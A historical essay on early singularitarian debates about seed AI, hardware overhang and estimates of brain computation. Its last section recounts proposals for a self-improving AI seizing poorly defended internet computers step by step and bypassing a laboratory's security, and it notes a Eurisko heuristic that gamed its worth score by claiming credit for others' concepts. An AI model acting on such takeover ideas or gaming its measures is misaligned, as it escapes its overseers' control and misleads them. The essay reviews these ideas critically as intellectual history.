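# Hardware overhang and the seizure of networked computers in early seed AI scenarios

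## What did early singularitarians mean by a seed AI and a hard takeoff?

A seed AI is a program, at first less capable than a human, that can redesign itself and use each gain in ability to make the next. The idea belonged to the singularitarians, a small circle of programmers and futurists who wanted to create greater-than-human intelligence and discussed how to do it on internet mailing lists around 2000. They expected such a program to start on fairly modest hardware. It would need more machines to go much further, and the internet already connected millions of them. If a new AI needs far less hardware than the world already owns, it can run in many copies or at high speed without waiting for new chips. Later writers called this a hardware overhang. Whether the singularitarians had good reason to expect one depends a good deal on the kind of program they had in mind and what computers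 could do at the time.

### The people and their lists

The circle grew out of the Extropians. *A double feature on the Extropians*, a retrospective posted on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes them as techno-optimist, libertarian transhumanists (people who want to use technology to overcome the limits of human biology) who were active online in the 1990s. The circle's prominent members included Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught AI theorist then about twenty years old, and Hal Finney, a programmer who had worked on the encryption software PGP.

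Yudkowsky did the most to turn talk of the Singularity into a programme. In April 1999 he announced a separate mailing list for people who wanted the Singularity as soon as possible. In *LIST: Singularitarians*, Yudkowsky (1999) wrote that the Extropians list had drawn three complaints: too little discussion of what to do now, nobody with the resources to do it, and too many poor posts. He vetted every applicant to the new list, and noted that the movement had more brains than money.

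Another mailing list, SL4, followed. Its name stands for "Shock Level Four", a point on Yudkowsky's scale of how much future technology a person could contemplate comfortably. Issa Rice's *Timeline of the rationality community* dates the list's first message to 6 February 2000 and the founding of the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, to July of that year. In *SL4 chat on Sat 5:30PM EST*, Yudkowsky (2002) invited the Extropians to SL4's first online chat and told them the list was moderated and meant mainly for advanced topics. The lists differed in style, but many of the same people read both, and the Extropy Institute lent the server for the chat.

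Three other correspondents appear repeatedly in the arguments about hardware. Ben Goertzel was chief technology officer of Webmind, a company trying to build a general AI, so he had a working system to defend. James Rogers and Eugene Leitl discussed the technical questions about processors and networks.

### A program that edits itself

On New Year's Day 2000, Yudkowsky told the Extropians list that he had published a book-length plan, with a target date of 2010 if work started promptly (Yudkowsky 2000, *SITE: The Plan to Singularity*). *The Plan to Singularity* (Yudkowsky 2000) defined the Singularity as the technological creation of a smarter-than-human intelligence and proposed to reach it by building a seed AI. Yudkowsky was in a hurry because he expected nanotechnological weapons to destroy humanity if they arrived first.

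His seed AI was to be designed module by module, because he thought a real mind would take a great deal of original programming. He thought earlier researchers had been wrong to hope that a few simple principles would yield a mind once someone added enough hardware or knowledge. Each module of the seed AI would handle one domain. It would have to represent the domain in data structures, then notice simple relations in it, then understand how those relations serve a goal, and finally invent a design that meets a goal.

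The domain he cared about most was source code. Humans have a visual cortex, but evolution gave them nothing comparable for reading programs, so Yudkowsky compared the human programmer to a blind painter working pixel by pixel. An AI with a "codic cortex" would perceive the structure of a program directly. That would make it useful long before it was clever, since it could help people to find bugs, and the same skill would lead by degrees to self-improvement:

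- The AI learns to translate programs from one language into another, and then to turn raw machine code back into readable source.
- Once it can do that, no part of its own program is opaque to it, and it can make itself run faster. Yudkowsky credited this idea, the "self-optimizing compiler", to a fellow singularitarian, Dan Clemmensen.
- Its programmers then explain to it, in a form it can manipulate, every level of its design, from the low-level code to the reasons behind the architecture. They give it better thinking as a goal.

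Yudkowsky expected the compiler stage to produce a highly optimised program that still could not do scientific research or hold a philosophical conversation. Only the last stage, which he named Elisson, was meant to overcome these limits.

Early singularitarians thought a seed AI could grow in two ways. It could raise its efficiency, meaning the intelligence it gets from a given amount of computing power, or it could acquire more computing power. Raising efficiency requires no new hardware, because the AI can edit its own code and run the new version on the machine it already has. A more efficient AI also gets more out of every computer it later acquires.

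The plan called for an open-source project and a commercial AI industry to do the work. After the Singularity Institute opened, Yudkowsky wrote in a note added at the top that much of this was obsolete. A private team would instead build the seed AI in three stages, because he now thought the work might take fewer resources than he had supposed.

### Eurisko, the precedent

Yudkowsky was willing to call one existing program a seed AI. Douglas Lenat, a computer scientist at Stanford, had built the program, Eurisko, some twenty years earlier. Johnson (1984) describes how it came about in *Eurisko, the Computer with a Mind of its Own*.

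Lenat's previous program, the Automated Mathematician or AM, started from 115 concepts in set theory and several hundred heuristics, which are rules of thumb. One of them was to look for examples of any new concept. AM combined and altered its concepts and arrived at the natural numbers, multiplication, the primes, and a version of Goldbach's conjecture. After the first 200 or so discoveries, the share of worthwhile concepts fell from 62.5% to under 10%. Lenat concluded that the heuristics, which he had written for sets, no longer suited the arithmetic AM had reached.

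Lenat responded by storing heuristics in the same format as every other concept, as a box with labelled slots, so that one heuristic could work on another. In an example Yudkowsky liked, "investigate extreme cases" became "investigate cases close to extremes". Lenat tried the new program, Eurisko, on Traveller, a war game in which players design a fleet on a budget of a trillion credits. He gave it 146 concepts from the game and had it fight simulated battles. It analysed each result, altered its fleets and tried again, adjusting a number that recorded each concept's worth as it went. After about 10,000 battles it had produced a fleet of 96 ships, most of them slow and heavily armoured, which won the American championship in 1981. The organisers changed the rules for 1982, and Eurisko won again. When Lenat gave it concepts about LISP, the programming language it was written in, Eurisko also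 modified parts of itself to make them more efficient.

This story suited the singularitarians well because Eurisko improved its own rules for improving things, and did so at night on a personal computer in Lenat's office. But Lenat came in each morning to encourage the promising conjectures and weed out the mistakes, and he gave himself 60% of the credit for the Traveller victory and Eurisko 40%. One new heuristic did nothing useful but rose steadily in measured worth by looking up the most valuable concepts and entering its own name as their creator.

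Yudkowsky became less impressed with Eurisko as he learned more about it. In 2000 he had called it the best existing example of a seed AI, or of any AI. After obtaining Lenat's papers, Yudkowsky (2001) explained in *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* that Eurisko's heuristics were arbitrary pieces of LISP, which other heuristics spliced and mutated. Many of the mutants crashed, and Eurisko discarded them. He now called it a first attempt at a seed AI "in a sense", with no general intelligence. He had been unable to find the source code, but *Doug Lenat's source code for AM and EURISKO* reports that it has since turned up in public archives. Eurisko is decent evidence that a program can usefully rewrite its own rules on one office machine, but not that such gains compound without a person guiding the program. AM's collapse suggests that the gains don't compound.

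### How high, and how fast

In February 1999, someone on the Extropians list asked whether a self-enhancing AI was possible on existing hardware. Yudkowsky (1999) replied in *Re: Is an SI possible with todays hardware?* with an ordered series of terms.

| Level | Ability | What it runs on |
|---|---|---|
| Seed AI | Much less intelligent than a human, but able to enhance itself and its ability to do so | Not specified |
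| Mortal | An ordinary human | A brain |
| Transhuman | Perhaps 2 to 4 times human processing power, or substantially smarter without being much faster | A supercomputer, or an enhanced human |
| Superintelligence | 100 to 1,000 times human processing power, at thousands or millions of times human speed | A planetary network |
| Power | The full computing potential of a planet's or a star's mass | Dyson spheres (shells around a star) made of nanotechnological processors |

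The figures are not quite consistent, since a thousand times the processing power would run the same mind a million times faster only if the mind had also become far more efficient. They come from a mailing-list post and are not reliable. The right-hand column is more informative because it pairs each step above the human level with more hardware. Between transhuman and superintelligence, the AI goes from running on one big computer to running on the world's network.

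By 2001, Yudkowsky tied superintelligence less closely to hardware. The glossary of *Creating Friendly AI* repeats similar multiples as a suggestion from someone he could no longer recall, and adds that a single desktop computer built by molecular nanotechnology would be enough for superintelligence by that definition. He now preferred to distinguish weak superintelligence, which is human thought at enormous speed, from strong superintelligence, whose thinking differs from a human's as a human's does from a chimpanzee's.

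"Takeoff" means the rise from roughly human ability to far above it. The same glossary defines a hard takeoff as a passage from prehuman or human-equivalent intelligence to strong transhumanity or superintelligence "over the course of days or hours". In a table elsewhere in the book, a hard takeoff can take weeks, and a "slow takeoff" takes months or years. The table's two definitions are not quite parallel, because the slow takeoff ends at transhumanity and the hard one at superintelligence. The glossary has no entry for "soft takeoff", now the usual term for the opposite of a hard takeoff. LessWrong's *AI Takeoff*, a later reference page, defines a soft takeoff as lasting years or decades. Below, "hard takeoff" means one that lasts from hours to weeks, and "soft takeoff" or "slow takeoff" means one that lasts years or more.

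The table had a safety purpose. A cautious forecaster assumes slow progress, but an engineer trying to keep an AI benevolent should prepare for the fastest and most violent change, much as a bridge-builder plans for heavier traffic than anyone expects. Yudkowsky thought a hard takeoff was the most likely outcome as well as the worst case.

### Vinge's premise

The singularitarians took the word "Singularity", and much of their idea of it, from Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction novelist. At a NASA symposium in March 1993, he named four ways in which superhuman intelligence might arise: computers might "awaken", large networks might do so together with their users, people might become intimately linked to computers, or biology might improve the human brain. Vinge (1993) argued in *Technological Singularity* that all but the biological route depend on better computer hardware.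 Hardware had improved along a remarkably steady curve for decades. Extending that curve, he said he would be surprised if superhuman intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030.

Vinge described a 1992 workshop whose participants disagreed about how much hardware had to improve to match the human brain. A minority put the largest computers of the day within a factor of a thousand of the brain. Most accepted the roboticist Hans Moravec's estimate that parity was ten to forty years off. Another minority suspected that single neurons do far more computing than people generally believed, in which case the machines might fall short by a factor of ten billion. Because these estimates differ so much, the steady curve of hardware improvement gives a date for parity only if one first assumes how much computing the brain does.

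Vinge added in parentheses that the software would probably be tricky, with many false starts. If so, self-aware machines would arrive only after hardware had become substantially more powerful than the brain. This is an early form of the overhang argument, which holds that the longer programmers take, the more hardware will be available when they succeed.

He also quoted the statistician I. J. Good, who had argued in the 1960s that an "ultraintelligent" machine could design still better machines, and that an "intelligence explosion" would follow. Good's process seemingly included building the new machines as well as designing them. The seed AI was a narrower and faster version of the same loop, since a program that rewrites its own code has nothing to manufacture. Yudkowsky therefore emphasized software. In his 1999 message, he said the world's existing computers might already be enough,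 given the right program and a way to make a substantial part of the internet work as one machine.

### The computers of 2000

Intel began selling a PC processor that ran at 1 gigahertz, a billion clock cycles per second, in March 2000, and reached 2 gigahertz in August 2001. Yudkowsky's writing reflects this rapid change. *The Plan to Singularity* describes a consumer's "16-processor 2GHz tower" as future hardware, but in June 2001 Yudkowsky used 2-gigahertz processors as his ordinary unit when he asked whether a bank of them could match the brain's hundred trillion synapses.

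In November 2000, ASCI White, an IBM machine at the Lawrence Livermore laboratory in California, ranked first on the TOP500, a twice-yearly list of supercomputers. It ran the ranking's test at about 4.9 trillion arithmetic operations per second. The previous leader, ASCI Red, contained more than 9,000 Intel processors of the family sold in PCs. Yudkowsky noted this trend, observing that supercomputers increasingly consisted of thousands of Pentiums wired together. Anyone could do the same on a small scale with a Beowulf cluster, a set of ordinary PCs joined by a fast local network and used as one computer. NASA engineers had worked out the method in 1994. When Yudkowsky looked in 1999 for technology that might turn the internet into a single parallel machine, he named Beowulf as the best he had seen, but said that the job would need something much better.

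The problem was the speed of the connections between computers. A typical cluster of the time moved data between its PCs at 100 megabits per second. Most online households used dial-up modems rated at 56 kilobits per second, nearly 1,800 times slower, and only a small minority had cable or DSL.

Slow connections hardly affected some jobs. In May 1999, researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, launched SETI@home, which sent small pieces of a radio telescope's recordings to volunteers' PCs. Each PC searched its piece for artificial signals while its owner was away and sent back a short result. Millions of people signed up, and the project worked well over modems because no PC had to wait for results from another.

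## How much hardware did they think a seed AI would need?

Between 1998 and 2001, Yudkowsky's estimates ranged from a few dozen office PCs to a hundred times the computing power of the human brain, though he usually said he was guessing. The estimates differ partly because they were for different purposes, since programmers might develop a seed AI on much less hardware than it would need to think as well as a person. The rest of the difference reflects disagreement about whether the brain is a good guide to what an AI needs.

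### From a hundred brains to a rented supercomputer

Max More, a philosopher and leading Extropian, doubted that a human-level AI would quickly become a superhuman one. In *Singularity Analysis*, Yudkowsky (1998) replied by relating an AI's intelligence to its efficiency and raw computing power, the latter of which stays fixed in the short run. He thought self-improvement almost certainly could not sustain itself below some minimum level of computing power. A godlike intelligence might write a suitable program for a Mac Plus, a desktop computer from 1986, but he did not expect a human or a seed AI to do so.

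He made two guesses at the minimum hardware. If human programmers are worse at their job than the biological process that wires a growing brain, their crude seed AI might need a hundred times the brain's computing power. It would take up 10% of the internet of 2018, plus a penalty for badly distributed code, and still run at "glacial speeds". If the programmers are better than that process, the AI might reach human-equivalent ability with a tenth of the brain's power, which might fit on the internet of 1998 or on a single supercomputer of 2018.

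The two guesses differ by a factor of a thousand, but they imply a sensible rate of growth. If the whole internet had a tenth of a brain's power in 1998 and a thousand brains' worth in 2018, it would have grown ten-thousandfold in twenty years, doubling every eighteen months. That is the rate people commonly quoted for Moore's Law, the steady improvement in computer chips. The choice between a hundred brains and a tenth of one rested only on a view of how well people can program.

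Oddly, a fast takeoff was more likely under the high guess. An AI that needs a hundred brains' worth of computing power because its code is inefficient has 99% of its hardware to spare once its code is as efficient as the brain's. The AI in the low guess has no such reserve, and Yudkowsky thought it might stay near human level for years, though no more than ten. He posted much of this argument to the Extropians list in September 1998, as *Human AI to superhuman*.

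In the February 1999 message that ranked minds from seed AI to Power, Yudkowsky wrote that a seed AI could run on one supercomputer in 2020 at the earliest, and on a Beowulf cluster in 2010. It could run immediately on a "super-Beowulf", the internet-wide version he hoped for, if anyone had written the AI. He did not explain why a cluster would be ready ten years before a supercomputer, but perhaps he was thinking that one can always add more PCs to a cluster. A super-Beowulf would have to span much of the internet, so at this point he did not think modest hardware was enough.

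Billy Brown had answered the same questioner, Jeff Davis, earlier that day by counting neurons (Brown 1999, *RE: Is an SI possible with todays hardware?*). He started from the fastest neural-network machine he knew of, which used 72 reconfigurable chips to simulate 37 million simplified neurons at roughly human speed. Several billion dollars and a couple of years' work on a special network might extend this to 10¹² simplified neurons. The brain has about 10¹¹ neurons, but each probably does much more than a simplified one, so Brown judged the network and the brain roughly equal. Davis had also asked about hardware for a superintelligence with a thousand times the synapses firing a thousand times as fast, which Brown thought was well out of reach. Brown was estimating the hardware needed to copy the brain's neurons, whereas Yudkowsky had in mind a designed program.

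In December 1999, IBM announced Blue Gene, a planned supercomputer that would perform 10¹⁵ operations per second. Yudkowsky told the Extropians that any half-decent seed AI should be able to adapt itself to the new machine. He worried that programmers might need such a machine to get the AI to the point where it could rewrite its own low-level code, or even to work out the AI's design.

In *The Plan to Singularity*, a few weeks later, Yudkowsky imagined that Elisson, the last stage of the project, had begun to show flashes of intelligence and was running up against the limits of the computers at hand. He saw three possibilities:

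- The Singularity Institute already has adequate hardware in its basement.
- The institute can rent adequate hardware for a few days and a couple of million dollars, which it does quietly.
- Adequate hardware does not exist. The team tries the best machine available, fails, goes back to research, and tries again when a significantly better supercomputer appears.

He did not say which he thought most likely, but he listed the rental among the reasons the institute would need large-scale funding. He also hoped that AI would change the chips themselves. He thought manufacturers could already fit a thousand primitive processors onto a chip, but built one complicated processor instead because nobody knew how to program the primitive ones. An AI that understood code could adapt existing software to the simpler processors, and supercomputers with a billion processors might follow. These would, "with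 any luck at all", be more than enough for a seed AI. The plan didn't depend on new chips, since hardware takes a long time to develop.

### Thirty-two processors

The smallest and most specific figure appeared on the Extropians list in August 2001, in Hixson's *The Dazzle Effect* (2001). Hixson gave the minimum for a seed AI as 32 processors running at 2 gigahertz, and thought the number came from *Creating Friendly AI*. Hixson expected that about $10,000 would buy twice as much by the end of the year, and that any reasonably profitable business could afford enough computing power for an AI by the middle of 2002. The $10,000 estimate was optimistic. Intel launched its 2-gigahertz Pentium 4 later that month at $562 each, so 64 of them would have cost about $36,000 without the rest of the computers.

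Yudkowsky replied the same day that he had pulled the number "out of thin air" as an example. It referred to an AI still in development, not to human equivalence, and he had chosen it so that a project could buy the machines at once. If human equivalence were that cheap, he wrote, somebody would probably have built an AI by then, "software problem or no".

*Creating Friendly AI* describes another, far larger hypothetical machine. In discussing whether AIs should evolve by competing with one another, Yudkowsky imagined a fairly mature seed AI, not yet transhuman, running on a hundred "Pentium IX" chips at 100 gigahertz each. Together the chips would provide 10¹³ clock cycles per second, about 160 times as many as the 32 processors. He then supposed that the AI could move to a machine a hundred times faster. When he discussed computing power directly, he wrote that nobody knows how much it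 takes to build an AI.

The 32 processors are therefore some evidence of the hardware singularitarians thought they needed for development, but poor evidence that they expected human-level AI to run on a small cluster. Yudkowsky told Hixson that any profitable business could already buy enough hardware to begin, if it knew what it was doing, and that this had probably been true in 1995.

### Counting the brain's operations

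Other forecasters based their estimates on the human brain. Moravec (1998), in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, argued that AI had tended to improve as fast as researchers got better computers. To estimate the computing power they would eventually need, he began with the retina, because robot-vision programs do a similar job. The retina detects edges and movement at about a million points, ten times a second. A program needs about 100 instructions for each detection, so matching the retina takes about 10⁹ instructions per second. The whole brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, so matching it would take about 10¹⁴ instructions per second. Moravec expected cheap machines to reach this level in the 2020s.

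His earlier book, *Mind Children* (1988), had put the brain at 10¹³ operations per second. It predicted that this much power would be available in a $10 million supercomputer before 2010 and in a $1,000 PC by 2030. In November 1999, Atkins (1999), in *Re: Hans Moravec*, passed on a complaint to the Extropians that Moravec now expected human-level machines only by 2040, ten to thirty years later than before. The complaint isn't quite fair, since it compares his older dates for hardware with a newer date for intelligence. His date for cheap hardware had become slightly earlier, even though his estimate of the brain's computing power had risen tenfold.

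Ray Kurzweil, an inventor and the best-known popular writer on the Singularity, estimated the brain's computing power by counting connections. A summary of his planned book, *The Singularity is Near*, reached the Extropians list in February 2001. Kurzweil multiplied 100 billion neurons by 1,000 connections each and 200 calculations per connection per second, and got 2 × 10¹⁶ calculations per second. The philosopher Nick Bostrom compared both kinds of estimate in *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (1998), with Moravec's 10¹⁴ at the low end and a count of synaptic signals, about 10¹⁷, at the high end. He concluded that hardware would probably match the brain by 2025, and might do so as early as 2004.

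On SL4, Dani Eder converted the same range into prices. Eder valued a computer that did one design engineer's work around the clock at about $3 million. If the brain performs between 10¹⁴ and 10¹⁷ operations per second, such a computer would pay for itself once 10¹² operations per second cost between $30,000 and $30. Eder thought prices would fall that far in five to twenty years, allowed seven more for people to put the machines to use, and dated the Singularity to between 2015 and 2030. In *RE: Dating TEOTWAWKI*, Michael LaTorra (2003) found the approach reasonable but judged the numbers too uncertain to help much with the date.

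Yudkowsky (2001) tried the method himself in *Human-level software crossover date*, also on SL4, and got a much lower number. He started from the roughly 20 billion neurons of the cerebral cortex, which form small vertical columns of about 100 neurons each, or 200 million columns. He guessed that each column does the work of a short procedure, about 20 machine instructions long, running 100 times per second. The total is 200 million × 20 × 100, or 4 × 10¹¹ instructions per second.

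This is 50,000 times lower than Kurzweil's figure. A factor of five comes from Kurzweil counting the whole brain and Yudkowsky only the cortex. The remaining factor of 10,000 comes entirely from their different estimates of how much computation a column does. Kurzweil's method gives a column of 100 neurons 20 million calculations per second, while Yudkowsky gave it 2,000 instructions per second. No experiment had shown that 20 instructions could replace a column. Yudkowsky himself didn't trust the result, and added that the software an AI needs is "not even vaguely" analogous to the brain's.

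| Estimate of the brain | Operations per second | Multiple of 32 processors at 2 GHz |
|---|---|---|
| Yudkowsky, April 2001 | 4 × 10¹¹ | 6 |
| Moravec, 1988 | 10¹³ | 160 |
| Moravec, 1998 | 10¹⁴ | 1,600 |
| Kurzweil | 2 × 10¹⁶ | 310,000 |
| Bostrom, 1998, and Eder, 2003 | 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁷ | 1,600 to 1.6 million |

The last column treats one clock cycle as one operation, so the cluster's thirty-two processors, each running at 2 × 10⁹ cycles per second, perform 6.4 × 10¹⁰ operations per second. If the brain performs between 10¹³ and 10¹⁶ operations per second, it is roughly 160 to 160,000 times as fast as the cluster.

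Cycles and operations are only loosely comparable. A processor of 2001 could complete several instructions in one cycle, or wait hundreds of cycles for data to arrive from memory. The brain estimates also use different units, since Moravec counted instructions in a vision program and Kurzweil counted events at synapses. Simulating one such event might take many instructions, or none if a better algorithm makes it unnecessary. The conversion could easily be wrong by a factor of ten in either direction. If the cluster were ten times more capable than the conversion suggests, it would come fairly close to the lowest brain estimate in the usual range but still fall thousands of times short of the highest. The cluster also has too little memory to store even one byte for each of the brain's hundred trillion synapses. That would take 100,000 gigabytes, and with one gigabyte in each PC, the cluster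 has 32.

Later work has not settled how much computing the brain does. In *Human-level hardware timeline* (2017), AI Impacts, a research group that studies AI forecasts, asked when a computer would match the brain's computations per second at a similar running cost. Its 2020 update gave a 30% chance that this had already happened, a 45% chance that it would happen between then and 2040, and a 25% chance that it would take longer.

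### Was software the bottleneck?

Yudkowsky distrusted estimates like Moravec's because he thought software, not hardware, would limit progress. In the same SL4 message, he tried to estimate how much software the brain contains. He supposed that 2% of the human genome is useful and that 30% of that specifies the brain, which leaves 20 million base pairs, or about 5 megabytes. He translated this into some 600 major subprojects with 25,000 components in total. A large team could write that much code if it knew exactly what to write. Yudkowsky also suspected that an AI would need fewer separate systems than the brain has.

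But the five-megabyte estimate covers only what a brain starts with. A person also learns for decades, and the genome does not contain what they learn. Moravec emphasised this in an exchange with the economist Robin Hanson (Hanson and Moravec, 1998). He wrote that the founders of AI had made a "giant mistake" by trying to reach full intelligence from the conscious surface of thought. He held that most human intelligence is unconscious and requires trillions of operations per second and terabytes of accumulated knowledge. If he was right, a small program could still grow into a mind, but it would need a lot of hardware to do so.

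Hanson pressed Moravec on whether hardware really drives progress in AI. If the speed of progress depends on the computer that a typical researcher uses, then giving supercomputers to a few researchers and firing all the others would speed up AI enormously. Hanson asked whether Moravec would endorse that. It is a good question, because AI and hardware can advance together without one being the sole cause of the other. John McCarthy, one of the founders Moravec was criticising, wrote in *Ray Kurzweil* (2002), a reply to Kurzweil, that human-level AI still needed fundamental conceptual advances, which might take five years or five hundred.

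Yudkowsky also believed that designed code could do the brain's work with less computing. Neurons fire at most a couple of hundred times a second, so a person who recognises a face in half a second has time for only about a hundred steps in a row. He suspected that the brain makes up for this by storing huge numbers of answers and looking them up in parallel. A processor that takes two billion steps a second can work out many of those answers when it needs them. He mentioned the idea on SL4 in April 2001 and was still defending it in 2008. By then he suspected that a correctly designed "midsize computer cluster" could do high-grade thinking much faster than a human, even with less total computing power than the brain.

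He had never tested this. One reader objected that the brain's parallel activity is real processing, more like a graphics chip's than a lookup table's. Yudkowsky had earlier listed considerations on the other side. Neurons are naturally good at recognising and completing patterns, which a computer might need enormous computing power to imitate. Evolution had also spent far longer refining the brain's simpler mechanisms than any programming team could. He wrote that the brain has far more raw power than any supercomputer of the time if each synaptic signal counts as one arithmetic operation.

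People on the Extropians list also doubted that hardware was the easy part. In September 2000, a participant in the thread *Robots, but philosophers* challenged a suggestion that human-level AI might be a year away. This person wrote that many experts were sure it needed computing power much closer to the brain's, and that nobody had a satisfying theory of general learning to run on such hardware. In January 2002, another member contrasted relentless progress in hardware with stagnant software. Leitl (2002), in *Re: Singularity and AIs -software*, agreed that software was a bottleneck but warned against taking hardware "for granted", because performance on real programs was not keeping up with Moore's Law. Leitl wrote that AI would need dramatic changes in both hardware and software.

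### If the Moon were made of computronium

Yudkowsky thought enough hardware could make up for bad software. His most extreme example, in the August 2001 reply to Hixson, was a Moon made of computronium, an idea he borrowed from Leitl. Computronium is a hypothetical material that computes as efficiently as matter can. Yudkowsky credited such a Moon with "endless quintillions" of times the brain's power. A programmer could use it to run an evolutionary contest between a trillion programs, each with millions of brains' worth of power. Yudkowsky doubted that he or Leitl would need as much as a week to produce an intelligence this way. It might even be enough to write one self-copying program that makes occasional errors and leave it to evolve, as in Tierra, a simulation from the early 1990s in which small programs compete for memory and processor time.

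Yudkowsky thought that people who knew what they were doing could start with a small cluster, but that people without that knowledge would probably need substantially more hardware than the human mind has. *Creating Friendly AI* describes the same trade-off as a falling line. The line represents the intelligence needed to create an AI, which Yudkowsky thought was far above any human's in 2001 but fell as computers improved. AI would arrive when the line came down to the level of the best project. Most people instead pictured AI arriving when rising computing power crossed the fixed level of the human brain. Yudkowsky remarked that anyone who could build an AI on a Pentium III, an ordinary PC processor of the time, was vastly smarter than he was. With a single machine that had a thousand times the brain's power, or a network that had a million times, someone might create an AI by accident.

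He found this alarming because more hardware makes an AI easier to build, and he saw no reason why it should make a benevolent one easier to design. Waiting for better computers would therefore let less capable people build an AI without making them any more careful.

A curve of computing power therefore cannot give the date of AI by itself, because the amount required changes with what programmers understand. Yudkowsky (2008) still held this view in *Sustained Strong Recursion*, which called Moore's Law a "red herring" and denied that one could use it to forecast when AI would arrive. The same reasoning undermines his own dates of 2010 for a cluster and 2020 for a supercomputer. It also makes the claim about small clusters hard to test, since anyone who fails to build an AI on 32 processors may not have understood enough.

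## How was a seed AI expected to get hold of the internet's computers?

A seed AI that outgrew its own cluster would need other people's computers. Until late 1999, Yudkowsky hoped the owners would lend them. Other Extropians expected an AI to break in and take them, and by 2001 Yudkowsky was talking that way too. Both plans end with one program running on much of the internet, but they can fail in different ways. Owners may refuse to lend their computers or want too much money for them, while theft works only if the computers are badly protected. Nearly all the surviving discussion comes from the Extropians list between 1996 and 2002.

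### Planetary Computing Day

In May 1999, the month SETI@home launched, Sasha Chislenko asked the list for computations worth spreading over volunteers' PCs. Yudkowsky suggested a "planetary EURISKO". Users would write their own heuristics, and on the first of every month their spare processor time would go towards one problem, such as predicting the stock market or proving a theorem. In return, they would get a licence to use the software. He added that Elisson, the seed AI, could not run this way.

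Yudkowsky apparently meant to change the internet until it could run his AI. When someone asked whether he had started building the AI, he replied that he first had to make sure there was "an Internet capable of running it". He worried that people would stop buying faster PCs because Microsoft's programs no longer used all the processing power Intel could supply. The internet's total computing power, which he wanted for his AI, would then stop growing.

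By that August, the Extropians had a SETI@home team and were discussing another to search for large prime numbers. Spike Jones proposed combining the two into a network that could run the group's own projects. Finney liked the idea but warned that few programs suit a loosely connected network. He cited Thomas Ray, the creator of Tierra, who had tried to let his digital organisms migrate between networked computers but had been held up by bugs. Brian Atkins wanted to add a market so that anyone who urgently needed the network could pay for priority. This alarmed Yudkowsky, who thought seed AIs would be "too expensive to run" if processor time had a price, unless people also kept up a tradition of donating some each month.

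*The next 100 months* (Yudkowsky, October 1999) imagines that by 2007 people all over the world donate their spare processor time to a charity on the eighth of each month, called Planetary Computing Day. The Singularity Institute started the custom, and singularitarians run it. In July 2007 the institute asks for the following January's day and gets it. Its press release says it is testing an AI, but is full of technobabble and never mentions the Singularity. A group opposed to the institute denounces the test, as it does every year, and the press takes little notice. On 8 January 2008 the seed AI starts running on the donated computers, and the Singularity arrives that afternoon.

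The donors in this story know that they are lending their computers to a charity, but not that the charity hopes to use them to end the human era. In August, Yudkowsky had already written that he needed a planetary computing network, open-source code for a seed AI, and a nanotechnology laboratory connected to the internet with "what humans call 'security'". He expected people to lend the computers, and he expected the AI to get past the laboratory's weak security and use it without permission.

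Bryan Moss objected the next day that nobody would give away processor time in 2007 if they could sell it to help pay the mortgage, or exchange it for a better video game. Yudkowsky agreed. If the custom did not catch on, he hoped people might use their spare cycles to improve AI programs on their own computers, or that those programs might benefit from swapping code over the internet. He had no other answer yet.

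Companies did try to set up the market Moss described. The Foresight Institute, which promotes nanotechnology, reported that an Australian firm called ProcessTree Network planned to pay towards people's internet bills if they ran its software. But a seed AI might still have been able to rent computers cheaply. Yudkowsky later supposed that a PC's spare cycles might sell for only a couple of dollars a month. At that price, ten million PCs would cost about $20 million a month, or less than $1 million a day. He expected to pay at least as much for a few days on a supercomputer.

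### Why Yudkowsky dropped the plan

Yudkowsky changed his mind within seven weeks. On 6 December 1999, in the discussion of IBM's Blue Gene, he mentioned that he had given up on running an AI across the internet and now hoped somebody would build massive supercomputers and rent them out.

A major part of Yudkowsky's earlier plan was to run the finished seed AI, which he called the "Last Program", across the internet. *The Plan to Singularity* gives a political reason as the main one for dropping this idea. He expected many people to dislike the Singularity when they heard of it, and a program that needs millions of volunteers can't be kept quiet, so it would be a tempting target for legislators and protesters. A rented supercomputer requires the cooperation of one vendor, who might believe in the project or simply "turn a blind eye".

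Yudkowsky also thought that too many things could go wrong with the internet version of the plan. He wanted any setback to cause a delay, not a collapse, and he threw away large, polished sections of a draft when he realised that this version didn't meet that standard. He still kept it in reserve, and suggested that singularitarians encourage the use of encryption in case they needed distributed computing after all.

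A smaller version survived as the "Planetary AI Pool", in which ordinary programs would share what they learned. If one person's word processor discovered a useful trick, other people's word processors could download it and try it out. Yudkowsky thought the pool might become one of the largest users of processing power on Earth, but he did not expect it to become a mind in its own right, because each AI would still think on its own computer. The pool would be no more intelligent than the smartest program in it. He also worried that the programs would find all the easy improvements in the first two days.

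### "Poorly defended" computers

The idea that an AI would seize the internet's computers is older than Planetary Computing Day. In October 1996, Clemmensen, whose self-optimising compiler Yudkowsky later borrowed, told the Extropians that a program might take over the internet and use its computers to become superintelligent. He got the idea from Vinge's story *True Names*. Sandberg, a computer scientist, replied that breaking into computers takes time, even for a superintelligence, and that a being clever enough to crack everything is "a myth".

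Clemmensen answered that the program could start with the computers that had almost no protection, use them to become more intelligent, then take slightly better protected ones, and so on. He thought such easy targets were common because administrators add protection only when it costs the owner less than a break-in would. This is a good point, since the owner of an office PC has no reason to consider the harm to everyone else if an AI acquires one more processor. But the rest of the argument requires each batch of stolen computers to make the program clever enough to take the next, and Clemmensen gave no reason to think that it would. Sandberg's objection applies to any step at which the defences improve faster than the program does.

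In November 1998, when another member praised the idea of a distributed AI, Leitl wrote that selling spare computing time might be nice, but asked how anyone would stop attackers from subverting such a system. He thought the world would be very lucky to get through the next few years without a global worm, a program that copies itself from computer to computer without help from users.

Yudkowsky made the best-known claim about theft on 25 May 2001, when Jones asked whether the world had enough computers for a fast Singularity if someone created a seed AI that year. Yudkowsky replied that the internet already had enough computing power for "transhumanity", and that Leitl and Christine Peterson, a co-founder of the Foresight Institute, preferred to call this power "poorly defended". If the internet had too little, he expected the AI to "hum around" with little effect.

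Four days later, Leitl (2001) agreed in *AIs on the Internut* that an AI could subvert plenty of hardware, but said the potential did not yet look dangerous because the processors were too limited and the connections between them too slow. He thought this might change in several decades.

Robert Bradbury disputed the claim. He estimated that a human mind performs at least 10¹⁶ operations per second and that the internet had 10¹⁰ machines performing 10⁹ each, so an AI would need at least one machine in every thousand. He doubted that it could get them, because most computers were behind firewalls, which block unwanted traffic from outside. He had moved several of his own machines behind a firewall after an attacker broke into one, and he thought most corporations were more careful than he was.

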